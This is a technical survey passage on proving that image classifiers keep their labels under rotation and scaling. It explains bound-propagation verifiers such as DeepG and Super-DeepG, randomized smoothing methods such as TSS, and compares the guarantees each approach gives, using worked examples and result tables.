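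Hölzl and colleagues estimate that their equivariant network loses its lead at about 267,000 training images. They recommend built-in symmetry when there are fewer than 100,000 labelled images and no large pretrained model. With a good pretrained model, averaging over the four quarter turns gives the same guarantee for those rotations and keeps the pretraining, but it requires running the model four times per image.

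## Verifying a range of angles: DeepG and Super-DeepG

Averaging over the four quarter turns gives no guarantee for a turn of 10 degrees. No useful network can be exactly invariant to small turns of every image, because small turns add up, so it would also be invariant to large ones. Verification methods are used to prove a weaker claim, that a particular image keeps its label at every angle in an interval, such as 10 degrees either way.

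Most later methods build on DeepG, a system that Balunović, Baader and colleagues introduced in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019). DeepG encloses all the rotated versions of an image in a larger set with a simpler shape. A second program then checks whether the network gives every image in that set the correct label. If the check succeeds, it proves that the network labels all the rotated versions correctly. A failed check may only mean that the set was too large, because it also contains images that no rotation produces.

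### Enclosing one pixel between two lines

As the rotation angle $\theta$ grows, each pixel takes its value from a point that moves along an arc through the original image. Plotted against $\theta$, the pixel's value is therefore a curve, and DeepG encloses it between two straight lines.

In an invented example, a pixel has brightness $v(\theta)=0.9-0.005\,\theta^2$ for angles from 0 to 10 degrees. DeepG first samples a few angles, such as 2, 5 and 8 degrees, where the values are 0.88, 0.775 and 0.58. It then looks for the line that is closest to the samples on average without going above any of them. Here that line is $0.98-0.05\,\theta$, which passes through the first and last samples.

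This line isn't yet a valid lower bound, because at 10 degrees it gives 0.48 and the pixel's value is 0.40. DeepG has to lower the line by at least the largest such violation. Sampling alone can't find that violation, so DeepG also uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a quantity can change. A pixel 10 pixels from the centre takes its value from a point that moves about 0.17 pixels per degree, so its value changes per degree by at most about 0.17 times the steepest brightness slope along the way.

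In the example, the pixel's value falls by between 0 and 0.1 per degree and the line falls by 0.05, so the difference $r(\theta)$ between them changes by at most 0.05 per degree. At 5 degrees, the middle of the interval, $r$ is 0.045. The ends are 5 degrees away, so $r$ can't be lower than $0.045-0.05\times5=-0.205$ anywhere in the interval. Lowering the line by 0.205 makes it valid but leaves it far below the curve.

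Dividing the interval into five parts gives a better correction, because no angle is then more than 1 degree from the middle of its part. The lowest of the five middle values is −0.035, so $r$ is at least $-0.035-0.05=-0.085$. The corrected line is $0.895-0.05\,\theta$, and the best possible line with this slope is $0.90-0.05\,\theta$. In general, if the parts have width $w$, midpoints $m_i$ and Lipschitz constants $L_i$, then

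$$r(\theta)\;\ge\;\min_i\Big(r(m_i)-L_i\,\frac{w}{2}\Big).$$

DeepG keeps dividing the parts with the worst limits until the result is within a chosen tolerance. It finds the upper line in the same way. With the same five parts, this line is $1.035-0.05\,\theta$, which is 0.14 above the lower line at every angle. Constant bounds on the pixel would have to be 0.40 and 0.90, which are 0.50 apart.

Balunović and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples grows, the lines approach the tightest possible ones to within the tolerance. In practice, few samples are enough. For turns of up to 2 degrees combined with scaling of up to 5%, DeepG certified 96.5% of images with 100 samples per pixel and 98.2% with 10,000 samples and a much smaller tolerance. Computing the lines took 1.2 seconds with 100 samples and 46.1 seconds with 10,000.

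### From pixels to a label

The verifier now carries the lines through the network layer by layer (bound propagation). Suppose a filter subtracts one pixel from another, and both pixels have the bounds above. With constants, the result could lie anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. With lines, the terms in $\theta$ cancel because both pixels turn by the same angle, so the result lies between −0.14 and 0.14.

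Setting negative numbers to zero makes the verifier's bounds looser. If a number $z$ lies between −1 and 3, the graph of the output bends at zero, and the verifier has to enclose it between straight lines. The tightest upper line is $0.75\,(z+1)$, which allows an output of 0.75 at $z=0$, where the true output is 0. Such errors can grow from layer to layer.

The verifier ends with a lower bound on the score of the correct class and an upper bound on every other score. It certifies the image if the lower bound is greater than all the upper bounds.

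### Why smaller intervals give tighter bounds

All these methods also split the range of angles and verify each piece separately. They certify the image only if every piece passes. Each piece gets its own pair of lines and its own run through the network, unlike the parts made by dividing the interval to correct a line.

A short piece of a curve is nearly straight, so two parallel lines can enclose it tightly. For the invented pixel, the closest such pair is 0.125 apart over 10 degrees, 0.031 apart over 5 degrees and 0.00125 apart over 1 degree. Halving the interval divides the gap by four. Constant bounds tighten much more slowly, and over the last degree they must still be 0.095 apart.

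For handwritten digits turned by up to 30 degrees either way, DeepG certified 86 of 100 images when it split the range into 6-degree pieces and 98 when it used 1-degree pieces. The network classified 98 of the upright digits correctly, so with 1-degree pieces every correct answer received a certificate. In the original experiments, trying 100 random turns per digit had produced no errors, so the certificates missing with 6-degree pieces were due to loose bounds.

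On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, by contrast, DeepG certified 87.8% of the correctly classified images for rotations of up to 10 degrees. Random rotations in that range caused errors in another 10.8%, which left about 1.4% undecided. Most of the images that DeepG failed to certify were therefore ones that the network did misclassify at some angle.

### Super-DeepG

DeepG is slow because it solves a separate optimisation problem for every pixel and determines step by step where to divide the interval. In April 2026, Cohen and colleagues, the group working on runway detection, published Super-DeepG, which replaces both procedures with fixed formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once.

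The new line-fitting step uses the fact that the best lower line must touch at least one sample, because otherwise raising it would bring it closer to all of them. Super-DeepG tries each sample as the touching point, computes the best slope for it directly, and keeps the best line. For the correction, it divides the interval into a fixed number of equal parts, enough to match DeepG's tolerance.

Each row of the table covers 100 test images, so the percentages could be off by several points. DeepG could not handle the larger network used for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

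| Images | Transformation | Clean accuracy | Certified by Super-DeepG | Time per image, DeepG | Time per image, Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | rotation, ±30° | 98% | 98% | 210.72 s | 0.40 s |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation, ±10° | 74% | 65% | 2,389.70 s | 7.58 s |
| TinyImageNet | rotation, ±5° | 59% | 18% | – | 3.73 s |
| MNIST | scaling, ±2% | 100% | 99% | 4.25 s | 0.16 s |
| CIFAR-10 | scaling, ±1% | 79% | 75% | 248.13 s | 0.83 s |
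| TinyImageNet | scaling, ±2% | 59% | 36% | – | 4.34 s |

DeepG certified the same share of images as Super-DeepG in both rotation tests. For scaling, it certified slightly fewer, 98% on MNIST and 69% on CIFAR-10. Super-DeepG was faster partly because it ran on a graphics processor, while DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. Sampling only 10 angles per piece further reduced Super-DeepG's time for CIFAR-10 rotations, to 1.90 seconds, without losing any certificates.

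The certified scaling ranges are very small. Enlarging a digit 28 pixels wide by 2% moves its outermost pixels by about 0.28 pixels, whereas researchers tested scale-equivariant networks over fourfold changes in size. However, the certificates cover every scaling factor in their range, including those between the scales built into a scale-equivariant network.

Larger networks are slow to verify even when the lines are quick to compute. Balunović and colleagues checked a residual network with 312,000 neurons for rotations of up to 2 degrees. Computing the lines took about 25 seconds per image, and carrying them through the network took 528 seconds. They certified 91.1% of the images that the network classified correctly.

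### Training a network to be verifiable

Whether verification succeeds also depends on how the network was trained. For digits shifted by up to 2 pixels in each direction, DeepG certified 12% of images on an ordinary network and 46.5% on one trained with shifted copies. Adding adversarial training against pixel noise raised the share to 77%. Balunović and colleagues explain that the slack around each pixel acts like noise, so a network that tolerates noise is easier to verify.

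Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, went further and included verification in the training itself. At each step, their program picks a random angle $\theta$ and a tiny interval around it. It computes limits on the scores over that interval and combines them into a worst-case output $\hat f$, which has the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. Training then minimises

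$$\kappa\,\ell\big(f(T_\theta x),\,y\big)+(1-\kappa)\,\ell\big(\hat f,\,y\big),$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $\ell$ the usual classification error. The weight $\kappa$ starts at 1 and falls to 0.5, so the network first learns the task and then learns to be verifiable. Because the angle changes at every step, the tiny intervals cover the full range over the course of training.

DeepG would be far too slow for this, so Yang and colleagues use constant bounds. The weights for interpolating between pixels depend on the transformation but not on the image, so the program computes them once for a whole batch.

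These bounds are fast to compute but loose. In one example, a 3 × 3 image with a corner value of 0.55 is scaled up or down by up to 2%. The program bounds the new corner value between 0.53 and 0.57, but the true value never exceeds 0.55. The upper bound is too high because it assumes that all four interpolation weights take their largest values at once, even though they can't add up to more than 1.

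Although these bounds are loose, they can still certify most images when the network is trained with them. They certified 94.2% of the 10,000 MNIST test digits against rotations of up to 30 degrees, taking 0.00045 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, they certified 63.2% of images against rotations of up to 10 degrees, and the network's accuracy on unmodified images was 80.5%.

The fast method does badly on other networks. When Cohen and colleagues ran it on the CIFAR-10 network from their table, it certified only 23% of the images, even with the 20-degree range cut into a million pieces. Super-DeepG certified 65% with 20 pieces.

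Training for verifiability can coincide with better accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained a network to predict a car's steering angle from a photograph of the road. With ordinary training, when the images could be turned by up to 2 degrees, the verifier could only prove that the predicted angle lay within a range of 180 degrees, which gives no information. Their method reduced the range to 5.43 degrees on average. The mean error on unturned images also fell, from 6.07 to 5.36 degrees, although a standard remedy for overfitting reduced it further, to 4.85.

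### Bounding a curve with several lines

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) keeps the interval whole but uses two lines for each bound. The pixel's value must lie above both lower lines and below both upper ones. In the invented example, a single upper line exceeds the curve by up to 0.125, even without a safety margin. Two lines that touch the curve at 2.5 and 7.5 degrees exceed it by at most 0.031. A second lower line would not help, because the curve bulges upwards and the enclosed region must be convex.

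The verifier then needs to run only once for the whole interval. On a small convolutional network with digits rotated by up to 10 degrees, using two lines raised the share of certified images from 20% to 48%. For scaling by a factor of up to 1.3, the share rose from 0% to 10%.

On DeepG's 30-degree test, the method certified 92.9% of the correctly classified digits, compared with DeepG's 87.8%. But Batten and colleagues also used a more precise verifier, which certified 90.8% with single lines, so the extra lines account for less than half of the gain.

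On this test, fast, simple bounds on many short intervals of angles worked better than precise bounds on a few long ones. With intervals of 6 degrees, Super-DeepG certified 86 digits, fewer than the 91 certified by the method with two lines. With intervals of 1 degree, it certified all 98 correctly classified digits in 0.40 seconds each, compared with 28.3 seconds for the published two-line result.

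### What one certificate covers

Each certificate applies to a single image. For a new image whose true label is unknown, the same calculation can prove only that the predicted label stays constant.

The proof also assumes a particular way of rotating the image, usually bilinear interpolation with zeros outside the frame. A different interpolation rule gives different pixel values, so it needs its own proof. Gandikota and colleagues found that changing the rule could halve worst-angle accuracy. Yang and colleagues show how to handle other padding rules by extending the image before rotating it and cropping it afterwards.

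A certificate for 30 degrees doesn't cover a turn of 20 degrees followed by one of 10, because resampling twice gives different pixels from resampling once. It also doesn't cover a second photograph taken after someone turns the slide under the microscope, unless that photograph lies in the enclosed set.

Finally, the formulas describe exact arithmetic. Unless the verifier allows for rounding, a certificate with a very small margin may not hold for the program as it runs. Verification does not change the network or slow it down.

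### When the camera moves

A camera on an aircraft or a car can tilt and shift as well as roll. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extended the two-line method to such movements. They assume a camera without lens distortion and a flat, unobstructed scene, such as a road sign or a runway.

If the camera turns sideways by an angle $\psi$, a pixel level with the image centre and $p$ pixels to one side of it takes its value from the position

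$$p_0=f\,\frac{p+f\tan\psi}{f-p\tan\psi},$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. With $f=100$ and a turn of 5 degrees, the central pixel takes its value from a point 8.7 pixels away, and a pixel at $p=50$ from a point 11.4 pixels away. The picture stretches as it moves, which no combination of shifting, rotating and uniform scaling can reproduce. The formula breaks down when the denominator reaches zero, but for the cameras and images in the study this happened only at angles of 72 degrees or more.

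A much smaller share of images was certified for tilts and sideways turns than for rolls, which rotate the image. On CIFAR-10, 69% of images were certified for rolls between 0 and 5 degrees, but only 10% for upward or downward tilts and 7% for sideways turns over the same range. On a set of German traffic signs, no image was certified for any movement, and 178 checks ran out of time.

For sideways turns on MNIST, the share of images certified fell from 76% at 1 degree to 25% at 5 degrees and 0% at 10. Durand and colleagues note that the usual remedy is to split wide ranges into smaller ones.

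The choice of padding moderately affected the results. For sideways turns of up to 2.5 degrees on CIFAR-10, black padding gave certificates for 34% of images, while repeating the edge pixels or reflecting the image at its border gave 42%. For turns of up to 5 degrees, every padding rule gave 7% to 9%. Reflection padding made no difference for the traffic signs. When a real camera turns, new scenery comes into view, and none of these rules can reproduce it.

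The study also tested a classifier that detects whether the runway is visible, to help pilots decide whether to continue a landing. Only 16% of the test images were certified for camera movements of 10 centimetres, and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. The developers had not trained the classifier for robustness. Some of the failures to certify may again come from loose bounds, since the enclosed set includes images that no camera position would produce.

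A system that acts on images needs a guarantee about the states it could reach, as well as a constant label at one moment. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) compute DeepG's linear bounds separately for each moving object in a scene. They then carry these bounds through the controller and the laws of motion to enclose every state that a simulated pendulum or cart could reach in the following steps.

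## Certifying rotations by randomized smoothing

Verifiers such as DeepG are slow on large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it needs only the network's outputs. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) was the first paper to apply it to rotations. That paper's method and its successor, TSS, both have to account for resampling, because rotating and resampling an image twice generally gives a different result from doing so once by the total angle.

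### A vote over random angles

Assume for now that rotations do compose exactly. The smoothed classifier $g$ turns the image by many random angles $\beta$, drawn from a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. It returns the class that the base network $f$ chooses most often:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\,\mathbb{P}_\beta\big(f(T_\beta x)=c\big).$$

If the image is already turned by $\gamma$, each copy is turned by $\beta+\gamma$ in total. The network then classifies the same family of turned images as before, but the bell curve of angles is centred at $\gamma$ instead of 0. A small shift can change only a few votes, however erratic $f$ is.

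Suppose that $\sigma$ is 20 degrees and that 90% of the votes for an unturned tissue patch go to "tumour". A bell curve of this width has 90% of its weight below 25.6 degrees, so in the worst case for positive $\gamma$, the network outputs "tumour" at every total angle below 25.6 degrees and "benign" at every angle above it. As $\gamma$ grows, the curve shifts towards the "benign" side, but "tumour" keeps its majority until $\gamma$ reaches 25.6 degrees. No other arrangement that starts with 90% of the votes loses them faster, so the label stays the same for every turn smaller than 25.6 degrees.

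In general, the label is safe for turns smaller than

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $p_A$ is a lower limit on the winning class's share of the votes and $p_B$ an upper limit on the runner-up's. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a bell curve with standard deviation 1 has a share $p$ of its weight. In the example, the formula gives $10\times(1.28+1.28)=25.6$. It has the same form as the result of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter for pixel noise, with the angle in place of the noise.

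### Resolvable and differentially resolvable transformations

Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if doing it twice always equals doing it once with a different parameter:

$$T_\beta(T_\alpha x)=T_{\gamma_\alpha(\beta)}x.$$

The function $\gamma_\alpha$ must be one-to-one and smooth, with a derivative that can always be inverted. For Gaussian blur, $\gamma_\alpha(\beta)=\alpha+\beta$, because the variances add up. Changing the brightness by $b$ and the contrast by a factor $e^k$ turns $x$ into $e^k(x+b)$. Doing this twice gives

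$$e^{k_2}\big(e^{k_1}(x+b_1)+b_2\big)=e^{k_1+k_2}\big(x+b_1+e^{-k_1}b_2\big),$$

which is again a change of brightness and contrast, although the brightness parameters don't simply add up. For resolvable transformations, a vote over random parameters yields a certificate much as in the tumour example.

Rotation with resampling is not resolvable, because rotating an image twice generally gives a different image from rotating it once by the total angle. If a patch arrives turned by 15 degrees, smoothing counts the network's predictions on the images $T_\beta T_{15}x$, but the proof needs its predictions on $T_{\beta+15}x$.

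Li and colleagues therefore define a wider class. A transformation is differentially resolvable if some resolvable transformation $\psi$ leads from any of its results to any other:

$$T_\alpha x=\psi\big(T_\beta x,\;\delta_x(\alpha,\beta)\big).$$

The parameter $\delta_x$ may depend on the image. For rotation and scaling, $\psi$ simply adds a difference to the pixels:

$$T_\alpha x=T_\beta x+\big(T_\alpha x-T_\beta x\big).$$

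This equation holds for any transformation, so it proves nothing by itself. It becomes useful when rotating an image by nearby angles gives nearly the same pixels, because a vote over noisy copies of the image tolerates small differences.

### Noise inside the vote

Fischer and colleagues kept the vote over angles and made the classifier inside it robust to interpolation error, the difference between $T_\beta T_\gamma x$ and $T_{\beta+\gamma}x$. This inner classifier is itself a vote over pixel noise. If the interpolation error never exceeds a distance $E$, and the inner classifier gives the same answer within $E$ of each image, the proof works as if rotations composed exactly.

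A limit $E$ that holds for every angle is hard to find, so they use one that holds with probability at least $1-\rho$. To allow for the exceptions, they subtract $\rho$ from $p_A$ and add it to $p_B$. In the tumour example, setting $\rho=0.05$ reduces the safe range from 25.6 to 20.7 degrees.

Fischer and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of guarantee. For a distributional guarantee, they start from unrotated test images and estimate how often rotating such an image could change its label. For an individual guarantee, they start from an image that someone may already have rotated in software and prove that the unknown original would have received the same label. To do this, they calculate limits on every pixel of every original that could have produced the image. The individual guarantee is stronger, but it takes more computation and gives looser bounds. DeepG and TSS provide only distributional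 guarantees.

They certified 50% of inputs for rotations of up to 30 degrees on Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of ImageNet. Li and colleagues object that on full ImageNet the method estimates interpolation error by sampling, so its 16% figure holds only against an attacker who tries ten random angles, not against the worst angle.

### Covering the range with sampled angles

TSS leaves out the vote over angles when it certifies rotations. The smoothed classifier adds only random pixel noise, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the program covers the range of angles in another way:

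1. It turns the image by $N$ evenly spaced angles $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_N$.
2. It computes a limit $M$ on the distance from any turned image in the range to the nearest of these $N$ images. Distance here means the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences.
3. It adds noise to each of the $N$ images many times and counts the votes.
4. It certifies the image if the same correct class wins at every sampled angle and

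$$M<R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\min_i\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(p_A^{(i)}\big)-\Phi^{-1}\big(p_B^{(i)}\big)\Big).$$

The proof uses the theorem for pixel noise, which guarantees that the vote can't change within a distance $R$ of any sampled image. Every rotated image in the range lies within $M$ of a sampled one, so if $M$ is smaller than $R$, they all get the same label.

Take a CIFAR-10 photograph of a ship, pixel values between 0 and 1, and $\sigma=0.05$. Suppose that at the worst sampled angle, at least 93% of the votes go to "ship" and at most 5% to any other class. Then

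$$R=0.025\times(1.476+1.645)=0.078.$$

For rotations of up to 10 degrees in either direction, Li and colleagues used 556 angles spaced 0.036 degrees apart, and the limit $M$ averaged 0.050. This is less than 0.078, so the ship keeps its label at every angle in the range. With the same network and votes, the check would fail if $M$ were 0.131.

### Finding the largest distance

The largest distance may occur at an angle that the program never tries, so the computed maximum needs a safety margin, as DeepG's lines do. Between each pair of neighbouring angles, the program tries $n$ finer ones and computes the squared distance from each resulting image to the nearest sampled image. If this squared distance changes by at most $L$ per degree, then between two fine angles $w$ degrees apart it can exceed the average of its two end values by at most $Lw/2$. Li and colleagues derive $L$ from the contrast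 between neighbouring pixels and from each pixel's distance to the centre. They also apply a circular mask, so the padding rule makes no difference.

The fine angles require turning the image but not running the network, and $M$ can be reused for other networks. Reducing $n$ from 2,000 to 200 cut the time for this step from 22.5 to 2.0 seconds but raised the average $M$ from 0.050 to 0.131. In a test that also allowed brightness changes of up to 10%, the share of certified CIFAR-10 images fell from 70.2% to 42.0% with $\sigma=0.05$. With $\sigma=0.12$, $n=200$ still certified 60.4%, because more noise gives a larger $R$.

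### Votes, running time and the chance of error

For each sampled angle, the program computes a statistical lower limit on the winning class's share of the votes. It divides the permitted 0.1% chance of a false certificate among the angles. Li and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 noisy copies per angle, so one small photograph with 556 angles could require 5.56 million runs of the network.

In practice the program stops much earlier. It only has to check whether $R$ exceeds $M$, so it moves on to the next angle as soon as the votes settle this, and it stops processing the image at the first angle that fails. It also treats all votes against the winner as votes for the runner-up. When $M$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.05, about 77 unanimous votes settle an angle. With $M=0.131$, it takes about 3,000. This is why the quick calculation of $M$ made certification slower at $\sigma=0.05$, raising the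 average time from 62 to 490 seconds.

Certifying an image against rotation alone took an average of 20 seconds on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it took 53 seconds for 10 degrees and 141 seconds for 30 degrees, and on ImageNet it took 2,358 seconds, or about 39 minutes.

A certificate still usually requires running the classifier on tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies of the input, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025). *COMMIT* (2024), which extends the method of sampled angles to vehicle detectors that combine several sensors, notes that certification is slow but usually happens before deployment. But the deployed classifier still needs a vote over repeated runs for each prediction.

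### What TSS certified in 2021

Li and colleagues tested 500 images from each dataset. They also attacked the networks with random angles and scale factors, and with searches that moved step by step towards values that were worse for the network. The table gives the lower of the two resulting accuracies. The ordinary networks had the same architectures as the smoothed ones but were trained only for accuracy on unchanged images.

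| Images | Range | Smoothed: clean | Smoothed: certified | Smoothed: under attack | Ordinary: clean | Ordinary: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | rotation, ±50° | 99.4% | 97.4% | 98.2% | 98.6% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation, ±10° | 83.2% | 70.6% | 76.4% | 88.6% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation, ±30° | 82.6% | 63.6% | 69.2% | 88.6% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | rotation, ±30° | 46.2% | 30.4% | 37.8% | 74.4% | 37.0% |
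| CIFAR-10 | scaling, ±30% | 79.8% | 58.8% | 67.0% | 88.6% | 51.2% |
| ImageNet | scaling, ±30% | 50.8% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 74.4% | 49.8% |

On CIFAR-10, TSS clearly improved on its predecessor, which had certified 37% of images for 10 degrees and 22% for 30. Its certificates also extended beyond the range used in training. The network trained for 30 degrees still had a certified accuracy of 48.2% at 50 degrees and 37.4% at 60.

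The results on ImageNet are less encouraging. Under the rotation attack, the smoothed classifier was hardly more accurate than the ordinary network, and under the scaling attack it was 13 points less accurate. Smoothing certified about 30% of the photographs but did not clearly improve robustness as measured by attacks. The method could not certify another 7.4%, although the attacks found no harmful rotation for them.

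Muravev and Petiushko (2021), in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, studied gamma correction, which brightens or darkens an image by raising every pixel value to a power $\gamma$. Smoothing gave a proof of robustness, but the smoothed classifier was hardly more robust in practice than the same network without smoothing when both had trained on gamma-corrected images. This suggests that the robustness in their experiments came from the training.

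### Why smoothing lowers clean accuracy

According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), smoothed classifiers tend to perform poorly because ordinary networks aren't trained on noisy images. The usual remedy is to train the base network on such images, as Li and colleagues did, but the noise still hides detail. For rotations on ImageNet, they used noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, half the distance from black to white, compared with 0.05 on CIFAR-10.

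The ImageNet results for three noise levels show that less noise doesn't solve the problem:

| $\sigma$ | Rotation: clean | Rotation: certified | Scaling: clean | Scaling: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55.6% | 9.8% | 58.8% | 7.2% |
| 0.5 | 46.2% | 30.4% | 50.8% | 26.4% |
| 1.0 | 32.2% | 20.0% | 33.8% | 17.4% |

With little noise, $R$ is often too small to exceed $M$. Adding more noise can increase $R$, but a lot of noise makes the network misclassify too many images. Sampling more angles would reduce $M$ and so allow less noise, but would take longer to run.

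### Rounding to 256 brightness levels

Muravev and Petiushko also object that most certificates, including those of TSS, apply to an idealised attack. Their proofs assume that the rotated image goes straight into the network, but saving it as an ordinary image file rounds each colour value to one of 256 levels.

Rounding typically moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.06, slightly more than the average $M$ in the ship example. A certificate that also covers the saved file must allow for both distances. TSS can do this because it can combine rotation with any further pixel change up to a stated size. On CIFAR-10, allowing an extra distance of 0.05 lowered certified accuracy from 70.2% to 64.2% for rotations of up to 10 degrees and brightness changes of up to 10%.

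### Smoothing over scale factors

Scale factors multiply, since enlarging by 1.2 and then by 1.5 enlarges by 1.8. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and the bell curve then works as before. Muravev and Petiushko instead draw the factors directly from a Rayleigh distribution, which contains only positive numbers and is not symmetric. They set its median to 1, the factor that changes nothing. If the winning class has at least a share $p_A$ of the votes, the label is safe for all factors between

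$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln p_A}{\ln 0.5}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1-p_A)}{\ln 0.5}}.$$

With 90% of the votes, this range runs from 0.39 to 1.82. For gamma correction, where the powers also multiply, the method gave better certificates for small factors than symmetric distributions did.

The same formula would apply to image scaling if successive rescalings composed exactly. To study the error, Muravev and Petiushko rescaled each image and then returned it to its original size, which loses sharpness. They found the interpolation error on CIFAR-10 too large for an inner vote over Gaussian noise to absorb with acceptable accuracy. The problem persisted on high-resolution ImageNet photographs, though they say it does not for rotation. Shrinking caused larger errors than enlarging, because enlarging can in theory be undone. They therefore suggest that asymmetric distributions could suit scaling.

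TSS avoids this difficulty by sampling scale factors densely, as it does angles, rather than taking a vote over them. It also fills the space around a shrunken image with black instead of returning the image to its original size, so its 26.4% on ImageNet is for a different operation.

### Smoothing methods after TSS

Later methods have mostly extended smoothing to other transformations instead of raising the certified accuracy for rotation. *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) trains a second network to imitate a transformation and derives the certificate from that network's structure. It can certify transformations with no simple formula, such as zoom blur and pixelation, which TSS can't. Its certified accuracy for rotation was slightly lower than that of TSS, at 95.7% on MNIST for 50 degrees and 65.6% on CIFAR-10 for 10 degrees. Hao and colleagues think this may be because TSS uses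 a bound made specifically for rotation.

*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) improved the certificates for resolvable transformations. It certified 49% of ImageNet photographs for shifts of up to 56 pixels in each direction, against 28% for TSS. Its theorem requires that two transformations in a row exactly equal a single transformation of the same kind, so it doesn't cover rotation with resampling.

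For rotations of up to 10 degrees, *DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) reports certified accuracies of 91.8% on CIFAR-10 and 39% on ImageNet, which look much better than the results of TSS. The classifier votes over random angles, with 100,000 samples per image and the same 0.1% chance of error. But the proof assumes that an attacker can change only the angle in the rotation formula. The program then adds the attacker's angle to its own random angle and resamples the original image once, so the two rotations compose by definition. If the attacker instead supplies an image that has already been rotated and resampled, the program resamples it again, and the certificate no longer applies. Alfarra and colleagues state that their results are not directly comparable with those of TSS or DeepG.

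## The guarantees compared and combined

Published results are hard to compare because the methods have different guarantees. The table lists the guarantees of the four main approaches for rotations.

| Approach | Inputs covered | Rotations covered | Certain? | Work per image | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction (p4 network) | all images | quarter turns | yes | one run | square image of suitable width, every layer symmetric |
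| Standard orientation | all images for which the rule picks a single orientation | quarter turns exactly, other angles approximately | yes for quarter turns, no guarantee for other angles | one run, plus choosing the orientation | the chosen orientation turns exactly with the image |
| Verification (Super-DeepG) | one image at a time | every angle in an interval, such as ±10° | yes | 0.4 to 8 seconds for a certificate | known interpolation and padding rule, network small enough to verify |
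| Smoothing (TSS) | one image at a time | every angle in an interval, such as ±30° | 0.1% chance that a certificate is false | 20 seconds to 39 minutes for a certificate | known interpolation rule, circular mask, no rounding of the turned image |

A "Yes" does not account for rounding errors inside the computer. The times come from different networks and hardware. A verified network runs as fast after certification as before, while a smoothed one may need up to 10,000 runs for each prediction, as Yang and colleagues point out.

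### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, DeepG certified 87.8% of correctly classified images, and Super-DeepG certified 65% of all images. These rates are equivalent because the network classified 74% of all images correctly. TSS certified 70.6% of all images for the same range, which is 85% of those its smoothed classifier got right. TSS therefore certified a larger share of all images but a smaller share of the correctly classified ones.

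The networks and test images also differ, and the samples are so small that chance alone could shift Super-DeepG's figure by about nine points either way and the TSS figure by about four. "Certified" also has more than one meaning. For example, Fischer and colleagues give both distributional and individual guarantees.

Percentages for different sets of rotations measure different things. An exactly invariant p4 network's certified accuracy over the four quarter turns equals its clean accuracy, which was 93.41% on CIFAR-10 for the exact network of Edixhoven and colleagues. This guarantee doesn't cover the angles in between. Super-DeepG's 65% covers every angle within 10 degrees of upright but not quarter turns, so neither guarantee implies the other.

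The construction of an exact p4 network guarantees that a quarter turn of the digital image will never change the answer, even for images nobody has tested. A laboratory with an ordinary network has to check each slide by running the network on all four rotated copies and comparing the answers. If they disagree, it still has to decide which to use.

### From a quarter of the circle to the whole

An exact p4 network and a certificate for an interval can together cover every angle. Let $T_\theta$ be a program that turns an image $x$ by $\theta$ in a single step, and let $\hat x(u)$ be the interpolated value of the original image at the point $u$. Let $Q$ be the exact quarter turn, which only rearranges pixels. For any whole number $k$ and any angle $\varphi$,

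$$(T_{90k+\varphi}x)(p)=\hat x\big(R_\varphi^{-1}R_{90k}^{-1}p\big)=(T_\varphi x)\big(R_{90k}^{-1}p\big)=(Q^kT_\varphi x)(p).$$

The second step works because $R_{90k}^{-1}p$ is also a pixel. Turning an image by 200 degrees therefore gives exactly the same pixels as turning it by 20 degrees and then by 180 degrees, since the second turn only rearranges pixels. Resampled rotations don't compose in general, but here the program interpolates only once.

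If the network $f$ is exactly invariant to quarter turns, then

$$f(T_{90k+\varphi}x)=f(Q^kT_\varphi x)=f(T_\varphi x).$$

Every angle is a multiple of 90 degrees plus some $\varphi$ between −45 and 45 degrees, so a certificate for that interval covers the full circle.

The image must be square, and the rotation program must turn it about the centre of the grid. Any mask must look the same after a quarter turn, as a circular one does. To be exactly invariant, the network needs symmetric padding and a suitable input width. The rotation program's padding must also treat all four sides alike for the certificate to cover images already turned by 90 degrees. Bilinear interpolation with zeros outside the frame meets this condition.

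Many published certificates are too narrow for the combination to cover every rotation. With a certificate for 30 degrees either way, the combination covers 240 of the 360 degrees and leaves a 30-degree gap around each diagonal. With 10 degrees either way, it covers only 80 degrees.

The combination reduces the range of angles that has to be checked. A verifier that divides the range into one-degree pieces needs 90 instead of 360. At the spacing that Li and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, TSS would need about 2,500 angles instead of 10,000. A p4 network with the usual number of parameters has twice as many feature maps as an ordinary one, which may offset some of this saving. An ordinary network made invariant by averaging over four rotated copies of the image gives no such saving, because the verifier has to bound the network's output on all four.

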